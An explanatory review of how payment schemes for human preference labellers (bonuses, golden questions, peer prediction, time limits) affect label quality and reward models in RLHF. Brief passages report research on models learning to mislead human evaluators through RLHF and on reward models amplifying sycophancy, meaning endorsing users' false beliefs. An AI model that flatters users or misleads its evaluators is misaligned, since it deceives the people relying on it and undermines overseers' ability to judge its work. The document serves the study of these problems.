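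In the most recent large experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a bonus didn't improve accuracy. The researchers asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check ten figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors. Everyone earned £1.95, and a randomly chosen half could win another £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%. Those offered the bonus rejected slightly more figures.

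The bonus was weaker than it looks, because someone with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence, or about 4% of the base fee. Skill also seems to have limited how many errors participants caught. They found 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. In a simple comparison, people who spent more time on the task were no more accurate, so the trial that Ho and colleagues recommend would have correctly indicated that the bonus would fail. However, slower people were more accurate once Beck and colleagues accounted for age, sex, attitudes to AI and other differences.

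Half the participants, again chosen at random, had to type the correct figure each time they rejected one, and they rejected fewer than the other half. These few seconds of extra typing influenced people more than the bonus did. Labelling forms can also make one answer more work than another. If labellers have to write a justification for "much better" but not for "slightly better", and the fee is the same, they earn more per minute by choosing "slightly better".

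A bonus won't affect everyone equally. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* cites a study by Yin and Chen in which money improved the work of moderately engaged people but had little effect on the very engaged or the very unengaged. For *ChatBench* (2025), in which people answered questions with a chatbot's help, researchers ran one trial with no bonus and another that added 10 cents per correct answer to a $5 fee. People seemed to try slightly harder with the bonus and had slightly longer conversations, but the results were much the same. The trials ran one after the other, so something other than money could explain even the small difference.

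### Time limits and the errors of paid evaluators

Even well-paid evaluators can't read carefully without enough time. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages. Each question had two options, and the evaluators had three minutes to decide which was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

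Before the model was trained on human feedback, the evaluators were wrong about its answers 42.9% of the time in one set of judgements and 40.8% in another, compared with 50% for random guessing. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The official answers came from people with no time limit, so careful readers could evidently work them out.

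The payment rule also gave people little reason to read. Someone who flipped a coin would average $2.25 per question, while someone with the evaluators' actual accuracy would average between $2.36 and $2.39. Three minutes of work earned 11 to 14 cents more than guessing. The evaluators may still have tried hard, since Wen and colleagues used their error rates to check their skills.

In a second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own. They misjudged 31.3% of the programs that the original model had written. Their pay depended on how confident they said they were:

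| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A student with no idea of the answer would earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain and $2 by admitting to being unsure. If p is the chance of being right, claiming certainty pays 1 + 8p dollars on average and claiming 75% confidence pays 2 + 2p, so claiming certainty pays more whenever p is above one in six. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged people from choosing "unsure", and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability. A developer who pays more for "much better" labels than for "slightly better" ones would create the same incentive to exaggerate.

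Wen and colleagues showed that experienced people offered a bonus for accuracy can still make many mistakes. They didn't vary the pay or the time limit, so their experiment can't show how many errors either one caused.

Companies that pay by the hour can create a similar problem by limiting the paid time for each task. At $30 an hour with a ten-minute limit, a contractor earns at most $5 for a comparison, and any further reading is unpaid. Unlike a fee per item, the limit doesn't reward contractors for finishing in two minutes, but it means they are least likely to read long answers to the end.

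### Training time and the threat of removal

Contractors may work on a project for months, while most of these experiments lasted minutes. Over months, it matters more whether the company pays contractors to learn the guidelines and how easily it can remove a contractor.

If a contractor spends five unpaid hours on training and then works for 20 hours at $30 an hour, they effectively earn $24 an hour. If the project ends after five paid hours, they earn $15 an hour. This gives contractors who expect a project to end early good reason to skim the guidelines, and people with better options good reason not to apply. Both effects on label quality are inferred from this arithmetic, because none of the experiments above varied the pay for training.

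There is better evidence on the threat of removal, though it concerns having single tasks rejected, not losing access to the work. Workers in the proofreading experiment found fewer typos when they knew almost any work would be accepted, so some fear of losing money seems to improve effort. The threat should only work if people believe careful work protects them, so contractors gain nothing from extra care if they expect to lose access without warning or explanation however good their labels are.

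Conscientious people can also quit because they are unsure of the standard. When Mao and colleagues asked workers why they had stopped looking for planets, many answered that they weren't sure they were doing it well. Some feared that a rejection would damage their approval rating, and others didn't want to hand in bad data. Very few had stopped because they had reached a target for time or earnings. Telling labellers how well they are doing might keep some of the careful ones, at little cost.

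### Letting a chatbot do the work

Paying labellers per item rewards them for handing the comparison to a chatbot, just as it rewards them for skimming. Cox reported that some of OpenAI's contractors were dismissed for doing this. The dismissals can't be used to estimate how common the practice is, because they include only the people who were caught.

A dishonest participant who uses an AI model could earn much more than the model costs to run. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and transcribing distorted text. At 25 cents per correct answer, a participant using any of the models would make an average profit of between $2.66 and $3.92 over 20 rounds of a task, after paying to run the model. The two most accurate models got 82.5% of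 the answers right and cost less than 25 cents per 20 rounds.

Preference comparisons are probably easier to hand over to a model than some of these tasks. The models did badly at counting zeros in a grid, for example, but they are well suited to comparing two pieces of text. Questions of taste also have no wrong answer that would reveal that the labeller had used a model.

Belotti and colleagues also promised the models money for correct answers, and the promise had no detectable effect on accuracy. A bonus can therefore improve a chatbot's labels only through the person using it, who might choose a better model or check its answers. A bonus for accuracy could also backfire by giving labellers another reason to use a chatbot that is more accurate than they are. *ChatBench* raised the concern that its bonus would lead people to look up answers elsewhere, but found no evidence that it did.

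Contractors paid by the hour don't earn more by working faster, but doing less work can still appeal to them. Someone who labels in the evening after a full-time job might be glad to let a chatbot do the reading, even though the pay would be the same.

Fear of dismissal deters people more when they expect the work to last. Suppose a labeller earns $3 per comparison and can do ten an hour honestly or 40 with a chatbot. Using the chatbot earns them an extra $90 an hour. If each hour of chatbot use carries a 1% chance of dismissal, they come out ahead on average unless dismissal would cost them more than $9,000, which is 300 hours of honest work at $30 an hour. Someone who expects the project to end next week has much less to lose, so the threat of dismissal is weaker at a company that offers only short, insecure projects.

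Labels from a chatbot would also pass many of the usual checks. A chatbot will often repeat its choice when shown the same pair again, answer obvious golden questions correctly, and agree with other labellers who are secretly using the same model. The developer would then pay human rates for AI labels that it could buy directly for about a tenth of the price, and would mistake agreement between labels from one model for agreement between independent people.

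## Paying for careful labels when there is no answer key

Chatbot labels can pass many checks because developers have little to check them against. Researchers who paid proofreaders a bonus for finding typos had planted the typos themselves, so they could count how many each person found. Preference labels usually have no known errors to count. If one labeller prefers a firm letter to a landlord and another prefers a friendly one, both may have read both letters carefully. The finished language model's performance is almost no evidence about any one labeller, because the developer trains it on labels from many people, often mixed with labels from AI.

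Without an answer key, a developer can mix in a few pairs whose answers almost nobody would dispute, show a labeller the same pair twice, or compare a labeller's choices with other people's. None of these checks measures careful judgement exactly, so a bonus based on them gives labellers a reason to look for ways to score well without judging carefully.

### Golden questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* sets two conditions for a good golden question. Its answer should be nearly certain, so that a wrong choice suggests carelessness rather than unusual taste. It should also look like ordinary work, so that labellers can't recognise it and be careful only there.

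The researchers find such questions with an existing reward model. For each pair, it estimates the probability p that people prefer the first answer, and the developer calculates

certainty = 2 × |p − ½|

Certainty is 0 for an even split and 1 when one response is sure to be preferred. The developer keeps the pairs with the highest certainty. On most of the six preference datasets the researchers tested, the reward model matched the existing label for over 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by certainty. Some answer keys will still be wrong. If one key in 20 is wrong, a perfect labeller will fail a two-question test about 10% of the time. The researchers suggest that human experts screen the list before anyone uses it.

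They tested the idea on 90 people from Prolific, who each judged which of two answers was safer in nine pairs. Two of the nine were golden questions. For half the participants, these looked like the rest. For the other half, the same two pairs came with a sentence saying which response to select, a common kind of attention check in surveys. Participants earned a bonus if they got both right. The researchers then looked at accuracy on the other seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers:

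| Type of golden question | Accuracy of people who got both right | Accuracy of people who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like ordinary work | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Includes an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gap between good and bad labellers was four points wider on the ordinary-looking questions, but with 45 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

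The instructions could also penalize careful work. One pair was about using social media to upset a former partner, and the added sentence told participants to select the answer that explained how to do it. Someone who carefully picked the safer answer, as the task required, but overlooked or distrusted that sentence would have lost the bonus. Such checks test whether people read instructions, which isn't the same as comparing two answers properly.

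Two golden questions are too few to make guessing unprofitable. If careful judgement always gives the right answer to a golden question, a labeller with attention rate a gets one right with probability (1 + a)/2. The chance of winning an all-or-nothing bonus B for getting two right is

((1 + a)/2)²

A fully attentive labeller always wins the bonus, and one with an attention rate of 80% wins it 81% of the time. Someone who guesses every answer still wins it one time in four, so guessing earns B/4 on average. In the Prolific experiment, the bonus was half the base pay, so a participant who guessed throughout would have averaged 1.125 times the base, while one who was always right would have earned 1.5 times the base. Reading all 18 answers properly therefore earned only a third more than guessing.

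More golden questions make guessing less profitable, but under an all-or-nothing rule they also penalise careful labellers for honest mistakes. With ten questions, a guesser gets them all right about once in a thousand attempts, but a careful labeller who is right 95% of the time does so only 60% of the time. A pass mark of eight out of ten works much better, because the careful labeller then passes 99% of the time and the guesser about 5%. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, partly because labellers can more easily identify and exploit a small set.

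A bonus based on golden questions rewards accuracy only on pairs where accuracy is easy, so it pays a labeller to avoid obvious mistakes. The labeller earns nothing extra for spending ten more minutes looking for an error in a plausible medical answer, because a developer would have to know about the error already to use that pair as a golden question.

The rule is unfair to labellers who correctly disagree with the reward model. The model was trained on earlier labels, and if the people who gave them favoured long answers, its most confident predictions may be for pairs in which one answer is much longer. A labeller who correctly prefers the shorter one would then lose the bonus. Expert screening protects against this only if the experts don't have the same bias.

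### Checking labellers against an expert or against themselves

To measure attention on ordinary pairs, a developer could have an expert label some of them again and count how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues show why this is expensive. In their model,

chance of agreement = ½ + ac/2

where a is the labeller's attention rate and c measures how well careful choices by the two people match. If they always match, c is 1. If they match no more often than two coin flips, c is 0. Suppose the labeller and the expert would each pick the firm letter 80% of the time. Then c is only 0.36, and even a perfectly attentive labeller agrees with the expert just 68% of the time.

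Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would have to check in four public datasets. For three of them, the number was between 100 and 500 per labeller, even under generous assumptions about what the expert knows. If a labeller produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to check a few hundred of them. A company that can afford this could have the experts do the labelling instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

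Their alternative is to show labellers some of their own pairs a second time. In the formula, 1 − δ replaces c, where δ/2 is the chance that a careful labeller gives a different answer the second time. Liu and colleagues assume that δ is small. In one set of calculations they use 0.02, so a careful labeller repeats 99% of choices. This self-check needs fewer items than expert review when 1 − δ is larger than the expert's c.

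Self-checks have a clear advantage when people disagree with each other, as they did in the kidney experiments. One pair of patients divided participants almost evenly, so agreement with an expert would have been close to 50% however carefully people chose. Each person's own repeated choices matched at least 76% of the time, which corresponds to a c of about 0.52.

How much a developer saves depends heavily on how consistent careful people are. The table gives rough numbers for distinguishing a labeller who always pays attention from one who does so 80% of the time. These numbers leave a one-in-20 chance of passing the less attentive labeller and a one-in-five chance of failing the attentive one.

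| Agreement at 100% attention | Agreement at 80% attention | Checked items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 88% | About 50 |
| 85% | 78% | About 200 |
| 68% | 64% | About 1,100 |

The numbers apply to both methods, where "agreement" means either agreement with the expert or repeat agreement. The last row is discouraging for self-checks because *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also found 68% repeat agreement after three days. If those participants were attentive, a developer would need over a thousand repeated pairs per labeller. The number may be lower, because Liu and colleagues assume that a labeller attends to a repeated pair either both times or neither time. If attention lapses separately on each showing, careless labellers contradict themselves more often and are easier to detect.

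A labeller can earn a bonus for repeat agreement without reading the answers. Always choosing the longer answer produces perfect agreement, and so does writing down the first choices and repeating them. Swapping the positions of the two answers before the second showing at least catches anyone who always clicks on the left, since that person will contradict every earlier choice.

Paying labellers to give the same answer when a comparison is repeated penalises attentive people who can see both sides. It makes labels more consistent, but this improves accuracy only if labellers achieve it by reading more carefully.

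### All-or-nothing bonuses and pay in proportion to quality

Once a developer has a measure, it has to decide how pay should depend on it. Liu and colleagues analyse this as a contract between a company and a labeller. The company announces a payment rule, and the labeller then decides how attentively to work. Attention takes effort, and the labeller dislikes risk, so they prefer a guaranteed $20 to an even chance of $40 or nothing. The company wants good labels at low cost, but it can observe only the result of n checked items.

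Ideally, the company could see attention directly. It would ask for a particular attention rate and pay a fixed sum just large enough to make the work worthwhile. With only n checked items to go on, pay has to depend partly on luck, and the company must pay extra to make the labeller accept the risk. The shortfall is how much worse off the company is than in the ideal case. As n grows, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to

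- 1/√(n log n) for an all-or-nothing bonus
- 1/n for pay that rises in a straight line with measured quality

Increasing the number of checked items from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its size with straight-line pay, but only to about 44% with the bonus. Liu and colleagues also prove that no payment rule can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of checked items.

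The bonus does worse because labellers adjust to it. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and a labeller aims for 97% to be safe. If the company checks more items, it measures their work more precisely, so the labeller can feel safe aiming for 94%. They always end up close enough to the pass mark for bad luck to cost them the bonus. Earlier work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii found that bonuses approach the ideal much faster when people can choose between only a few levels of effort, because they can't reduce their effort slightly.

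With few checked items, the bonus has a real advantage. Suppose a company repeats 20 pairs and has $20 to spend. It can pay $1 for each match, or $20 for at least 18 matches. If a fully attentive labeller matches 98% of the time, average earnings are:

| Attention rate | $1 per match | $20 for at least 18 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10.00 | Less than 1 cent |
| 80% | $17.68 | $11.71 |
| 100% | $19.60 | $19.86 |

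The bonus pays almost nothing for guessing, and raising attention from 80% to 100% earns a labeller over $8 more on average, compared with about $2 more under straight-line pay. But a labeller with 80% attention receives either $20 or nothing, largely by luck, whereas straight-line pay would usually give that person within a dollar or two of $17.68. A company using straight-line pay could avoid overpaying guessers by lowering the base fee and paying more per match. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, which extends the result on bonuses to golden questions, adds that a pass mark gives the company clearer control over how attentive labellers choose to be.

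These mathematical results assume an idealised labeller who dislikes risk. If labellers cared only about their average pay, checking one item would in theory be enough, provided the company could attach a large enough reward or penalty to it. The rates describe how quickly the shortfall shrinks, not its initial size.

A bigger limitation is that labellers in the model can improve their results only by paying attention. Real labellers can also choose the longer answer every time. Labellers who did this would collect the money under either payment rule, and checking more items would only make their payment more certain.

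### Why paying for agreement rewards guessing the majority

The third measure compares labellers with each other. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score a person's report against other people's reports instead of an answer key. The simplest version pays a fixed amount each time two reports match.

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of two people who earn money if they describe a picture in the same way. One recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that the other will, so the profitable answer is "lynx". The rule pays people to leave out whatever they know that others don't. Under the same rule, a doctor labelling preferences would earn more by ignoring a rare drug interaction in an otherwise better-looking answer.

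Paying labellers to match each other can corrupt a whole dataset, as an invented example shows. Suppose careful labellers prefer the longer answer in 80% of pairs. Two of them judging the same pair both choose the longer answer 68% of the time and both choose the shorter one 8% of the time, so they agree on 76% of pairs. A labeller who always chooses the longer answer without reading will agree with a careful colleague on 80%. At $1 per match, a labeller who reads both answers earns an average of four cents less per pair and does more work.

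The standard correction is to subtract the agreement that would occur anyway. The developer also compares the labeller's choice on one pair with the colleague's choice on a different, unrelated pair:

| | Honest labeller | Always chooses the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the same pair | 76% | 80% |
| Agreement on unrelated pairs | 68% | 80% |
| Difference | 8 points | 0 |

Two honest labellers agree on unrelated pairs 68% of the time because each chooses the longer answer 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). They agree more often when they judge the same pair, because both have noticed something about those particular answers. Someone who ignores the answers is no more likely to agree with a colleague on the same pair than on unrelated pairs. In this example, the expected score of a labeller who sometimes flips a coin is 8 points multiplied by their attention rate, so the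 score is proportional to the attention a developer wants to pay for.

The correction works only for habits that the developer includes in the scoring. The table includes length by counting each label as "longer" or "shorter". Developers usually shuffle the answers and record which side won instead, so any two people agree on unrelated pairs 50% of the time. The honest labeller's score then becomes 76 − 50 = 26 points, while the one who always chooses the longer answer gets 80 − 50 = 30. If everybody chooses the longer answer, they agree on every pair and each scores 100 − 50 = 50. A developer can prevent this by scoring labels by length, but labellers could settle on bullet points or a confident tone instead.

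Even with the correction, the rule is unfair to people with unusual tastes. A labeller whose careful preferences are unrelated to those of colleagues has an expected score of zero, the same as someone who flips coins. When the labels are meant to represent public opinion, the developer needs these labellers in the dataset, but the rule gives them a reason to leave or conform.

### Comparisons and transitivity

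Unlike a picture description, a preference comparison gives information about other comparisons. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this to pay people who judge only one pair each. Suppose a labeller prefers the firm letter to the friendly one. The developer picks a third letter and finds two other labellers, one who compared it with the friendly letter and one who compared it with the firm letter. If the firm letter is better, the third letter should do better against the friendly one than against the firm one.

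With labels coded as 1 and −1, the payment is

(own label × first colleague's label) − (own label × second colleague's label)

Our labeller earns 2 if the third letter beat the friendly one and lost to the firm one, loses 2 if it lost to the friendly one and beat the firm one, and otherwise gets nothing.

Labelers earn more by reporting honestly under this rule if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C more often than A beats B or B beats C. Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing data about people's tastes in sushi. The data didn't fit the assumption perfectly, but the rule still rewarded honest reports more than false ones. Preferences over long chatbot answers may fit it less well, because they can be circular. The rule also doesn't discourage a shared habit of choosing by length, since those choices are perfectly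 transitive.

### Stronger guarantees for honest labellers

Most peer prediction rules guarantee only that honesty gives the highest average score if everyone else is honest. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that this isn't enough when pay depends on a pass mark, because an honest labeller can have a higher average score than a dishonest one and still be less likely to pass.

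One existing rule, the peer truth serum, pays labellers for agreeing, and pays more the rarer the answer, in inverse proportion to how common it is. In the example above, a match on "longer" would pay $1.25 and a match on "shorter" would pay $5. An honest labeller averages $1.25 a pair, while someone who always reports "shorter" averages $1.00. But the dishonest labeller gets the $5 20% of the time and the honest one only 8%, so if the company gave a bonus only for the top score, it would reward dishonesty.

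Zhang and colleagues therefore look for rules under which an honest labeller is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whatever the pass mark and however much they dislike risk. A simple way to guarantee this is to make the score set the labeller's chance of winning a fixed prize. In the example, each dollar of score could add 20 percentage points to that chance, so an honest labeller would win 25% of the time and one who always reports "shorter" would win 20% of the time. But luck then has a large effect on pay, so a careful labeller can easily earn less than a careless one.

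They also propose a rule called enforced agreement, which involves less luck. The company decides in advance how many labels of each kind a report should contain, and randomly flips any excess before scoring. Suppose it requires 80 "longer" and 20 "shorter" labels in every hundred. Someone who reported "longer" every time would have 20 labels flipped, and their agreement with an honest colleague would fall from 80% to 68%. An honest labeller's agreement with that colleague would stay at about 76%. The full guarantee holds only for questions with two possible answers, which covers most preference labels.

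*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) showed that an even simpler rule gives the same guarantee for rankings. Each labeller ranks several answers, and the score is the number of pairs of answers that two labellers put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders. Four answers make six pairs, so agreeing on five and disagreeing on one scores 4. The rule also works when labellers pick only their top few answers or sort them into tiers.

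This scheme also pays for raw agreement, but Chen and colleagues avoid the lynx problem by making two assumptions about what labellers know. Before reading the answers, a labeller must have no reason to expect any particular one to win. After reading them, the order that seems right to the labeller must be more likely than not to seem right to another labeller. Under these assumptions, a labeller can guess the majority's choice only by judging the answers.

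Chen and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that people may share information unrelated to quality, as when reviewers of academic papers rank them by the authors' universities. Labellers could use length in the same way when they judge chatbot answers. The assumptions also exclude labellers who know that their tastes are unusual, because they expect colleagues to disagree with them.

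Labellers could also agree in advance to submit the same ranking every time. Chen and colleagues suggest preventing this by shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each person. Shuffling is harmless, but rephrasing could change the tone that labellers are supposed to judge.

The researchers tested the rule on simulated labellers and on an existing set of sushi rankings. In the simulations, honest rankings were more likely than random ones to reach any given level of pay. With the sushi data, honest rankings usually earned more, but the guarantee didn't hold at every level. As the researchers scrambled one person's sushi ranking further, that person's average score fell steadily. The tests don't show how people would respond to the rule, because nobody in them was choosing answers to earn money.

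### What people do when they are paid this way

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. According to Lehmann's review, workers on Mechanical Turk played a repeated game in which each privately received one of two signals and then reported one. The researchers told them how much every combination of reports would pay. The workers soon began coordinating on untruthful reports that paid more than honest ones. A comparison group that earned a fixed amount per round told the truth more often.

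Lehmann lists reasons why this may overstate the danger. The game was simple enough to see through, and players had many rounds in which to learn to coordinate. Honesty also took no effort, because players only had to pass on a signal they had already received, and a fixed payment looks best under those conditions. In labelling, honest judgement requires reading two long answers, and a fixed payment gives no reason to do so. But commercial contractors may spend months on a project, which gives them more time to work out a profitable shortcut than any experiment would.

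There is little other experimental evidence. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 payment rules of this kind and concluded that the evidence for them is too weak to recommend using them yet. The main problem is that most of the rules are very hard to explain, and a rule can't make people more honest if they don't understand how their answers affect their pay.

Instead of explaining the rule, researchers have often just told people that honest answers will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works well. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people giving away real earnings donated 44%. People who answered hypothetically said they would donate 77%, but those who had also been told that honesty pays said 47%. Frank and colleagues asked people to report coin flips and paid extra for heads. Telling people that an algorithm could detect honesty reduced cheating,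 and showing them their actual scores added little. One of the two schemes that worked for Shaw, Horton and Chen also used the intimidation method.

However, the claim that honesty earns the most may not be true. It holds only if other people are honest and the rule's assumptions are met, and Lehmann cites a study in which honest participants did not earn the most. Labellers who see their pay every week for months would have a good chance of noticing if the claim were false, and might then stop believing the developer's other instructions.

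Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments is better evidence that a payment rule itself can work. Participants said which names they recognised on a list that included invented ones. The researchers scored them with the Bayesian truth serum, a rule that compares people's answers with predictions of how others will answer. Nobody told the participants that honesty would pay, but they saw their scores during the survey and claimed to recognise fewer invented names as it went on.

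The most promising result comes from scoring people against experts instead of against each other. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people on Prolific to make ten forecasts. Some earned a fixed fee, some earned more for being close to the true outcome, and some earned more for being close to the predictions of a separate group of proven forecasters. People paid for being close to the proven forecasters were significantly more accurate than those paid a fixed fee. They were about as accurate as those paid for being close to the true outcome, and they spent as much time on the questions.

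Lehmann suggests that this worked because participants expected the experts to be nearly right, so the best way to match them was to look for the truth. A developer could pay labellers for matching a small panel of careful specialists on a random sample of pairs. This would probably reward accuracy on factual errors or company policy, although a labeller who knows something the panel doesn't would still have a reason not to use that knowledge. On tone and taste, it would train labellers to imitate the panel.

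## What inconsistent labels do to a reward model

No payment rule removes every careless label, so a developer also needs to know how much harm the remaining ones do. For pure guessing, the attention model gives the answer. Suppose careful labellers would choose the firm letter to the landlord over the friendly one 90% of the time, but they judge only 70% of pairs with care and flip a coin on the rest. The firm letter's share of the labels is then

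0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90/10 choice gives a score gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and a 78/22 choice gives a gap of ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27. The firm letter still scores higher, but its lead is more than 40% smaller.

| Choice when careful | Correct gap | Labels at 70% attention | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 57/43 | 0.28 |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 78/22 | 1.27 |
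| 99/1 | 4.60 | 84/16 | 1.68 |

Large gaps between reward scores shrink the most. People who guess choose an answer half the time however bad it is, so at this attention rate even the worst answer gets at least 15% of the labels, and the learned gap can't exceed ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. An answer so dangerous that no careful reader would choose it therefore scores only a little lower than one that careful readers choose one time in ten.

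More labels make the order more certain. A majority of nine labellers at 70% attention favours the firm letter 97% of the time, about as often as a majority of three careful ones. But extra labels only give a more precise estimate of the 78/22 split, so they don't restore the gap.

If every gap shrank equally, a developer could compensate by giving the scores more weight when training the language model. But attention probably varies with the material. If labellers read 95% of jokes with care but only 50% of answers about contracts, the same 90/10 preference produces a gap of 1.99 for jokes and 0.85 for contracts. Training would then improve the jokes more than the answers about contracts.

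### Errors that lean one way

People who skim rarely choose at random. They notice a letter's tone at a glance and miss its mistakes. Suppose the friendly letter cites a law that doesn't exist. Labellers who check the law prefer the firm letter 77% of the time, while those who read only for tone prefer the friendly one 73% of the time. If labellers check the law in 30% of cases, the firm letter gets

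0.3 × 0.77 + 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.42

of the labels. The reward model now puts the two letters in the wrong order, and collecting more labels only makes it more certain to do so. The same happens with any mistake that enough labellers share, such as favouring length or a confident tone, or the drift towards comforting answers that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect among strained labellers.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. Sharma and colleagues had already found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

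Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited labels, so random error averages out. For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, they take the log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing answer, then average these over all such pairs. If the average is positive and the labels fit the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average. Even light training on those scores then makes the language model agree more.

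Harder training amplifies a bias in the labels. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question agree with the user, and labellers prefer agreeing answers 60/40, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. If the answers are otherwise equal, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.41β), or about 1.5^β, where β measures how hard the developer trains. The share of agreeing answers rises to 60% at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10.

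Random guessing can also tilt a reward model toward agreement. Suppose there is one agreeing answer and ten equally common corrections, nine dull and one excellent. Careful labellers prefer the agreeing answer to each dull correction 60% of the time, but prefer the excellent correction to the agreeing answer 99% of the time. The log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer average −0.09, so corrections score slightly higher on average. If labellers guess at random on 30% of pairs (an attention rate of 70%), the average becomes +0.09. Every pair is still in the right order, but guessing has shrunk the one large gap far more than the nine small ones, so light training would now increase agreement.

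Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models for this tilt using factual questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the top-scoring answer from a larger batch led to more agreement, while on the others it led to less. The experiment doesn't show that labellers caused the tilt, because it could also arise when a reward model fails to distinguish true answers from false ones.

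Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when people label answers to their own questions, since they may share the misconception in the question. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if they are right, it would be a serious drawback of collecting labels from users. The researchers also propose penalising answers that endorse a false belief, by just enough to stop training from increasing agreement. That requires software that reliably recognises agreement, even when implied.

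### What happens when researchers swap labels

Besides testing whether people notice swapped choices, Wu trained reward models on deliberately damaged labels from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs, picked at random, and trained both DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (about 2 billion) on each version.

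Swapping a share s of the labels has the same effect on the average label as an attention rate of 1 − 2s. Swapping 15% of the labels is therefore equivalent to the 70% attention rate in the example above, and swapping 50% leaves no information.

Wu measured the margin, which is the average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers in the test pairs. On a curve fitted to the results, the margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma, equivalent to attention rates of about 67% and 35%. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that an ideal reward model at 35% attention would keep at most 35% of its margin, but Gemma kept half. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to models trained on limited data. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the dataset's labels were already wrong before any were swapped, which would mean that DeBERTa's margin halved at a total error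 rate of roughly 23–26%.

Accuracy on the test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%, and reached chance only at 50%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the shrinking gap between the scores. Changes in the model's choices can also cancel out. With 10% of labels swapped, the reward model's choice changed on 11% of the test pairs, but nearly half of those changes turned a wrong choice into a right one. Some of the changes would probably have happened in any retraining.

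Wu then swapped the labels on only the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, which nearly destroyed both models' ability to tell good answers from bad. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins did much less harm. Wu argues that reward models learn mostly from close pairs. This can't be the whole explanation, because a swapped label on a clear pair should change the scores most. The test was also harsher than real carelessness, because Wu reversed every label in the close group, while a labeller who guesses gets only half of them wrong.

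The damaged models were also worse at selecting answers. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated up to 64 answers, used a reward model to choose one, and scored the choice with the undamaged model. Choosing with the undamaged model raised the score by 0.335 over a random pick. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Yet every damaged model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates increased, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement. The scoring model was itself trained on the same dataset, so it may have shared its biases.

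Random swaps are meant to simulate human error but may not resemble it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead chose which labels to swap using a formula based on features of the answers, such as their length. They trained a small language model directly on the labels, using direct preference optimization.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, random swaps (Wu) | Fall in accuracy, swaps that depend on the answers (Xu and colleagues) |
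|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 9.6 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 12.8 points |

The two experiments used different data, models and training methods, so they can only be compared loosely. But the comparison fits the expectation that patterned mistakes do more harm than random ones. If so, Wu's results understate the damage from real labellers.

### More labels per pair or more pairs

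A developer with a fixed budget can buy three labels for each pair, or one label each for three times as many pairs. If errors are independent, taking the majority of three raises the share of labels for the favoured letter from 78% to

0.78³ + 3 × 0.78² × 0.22 = 88%

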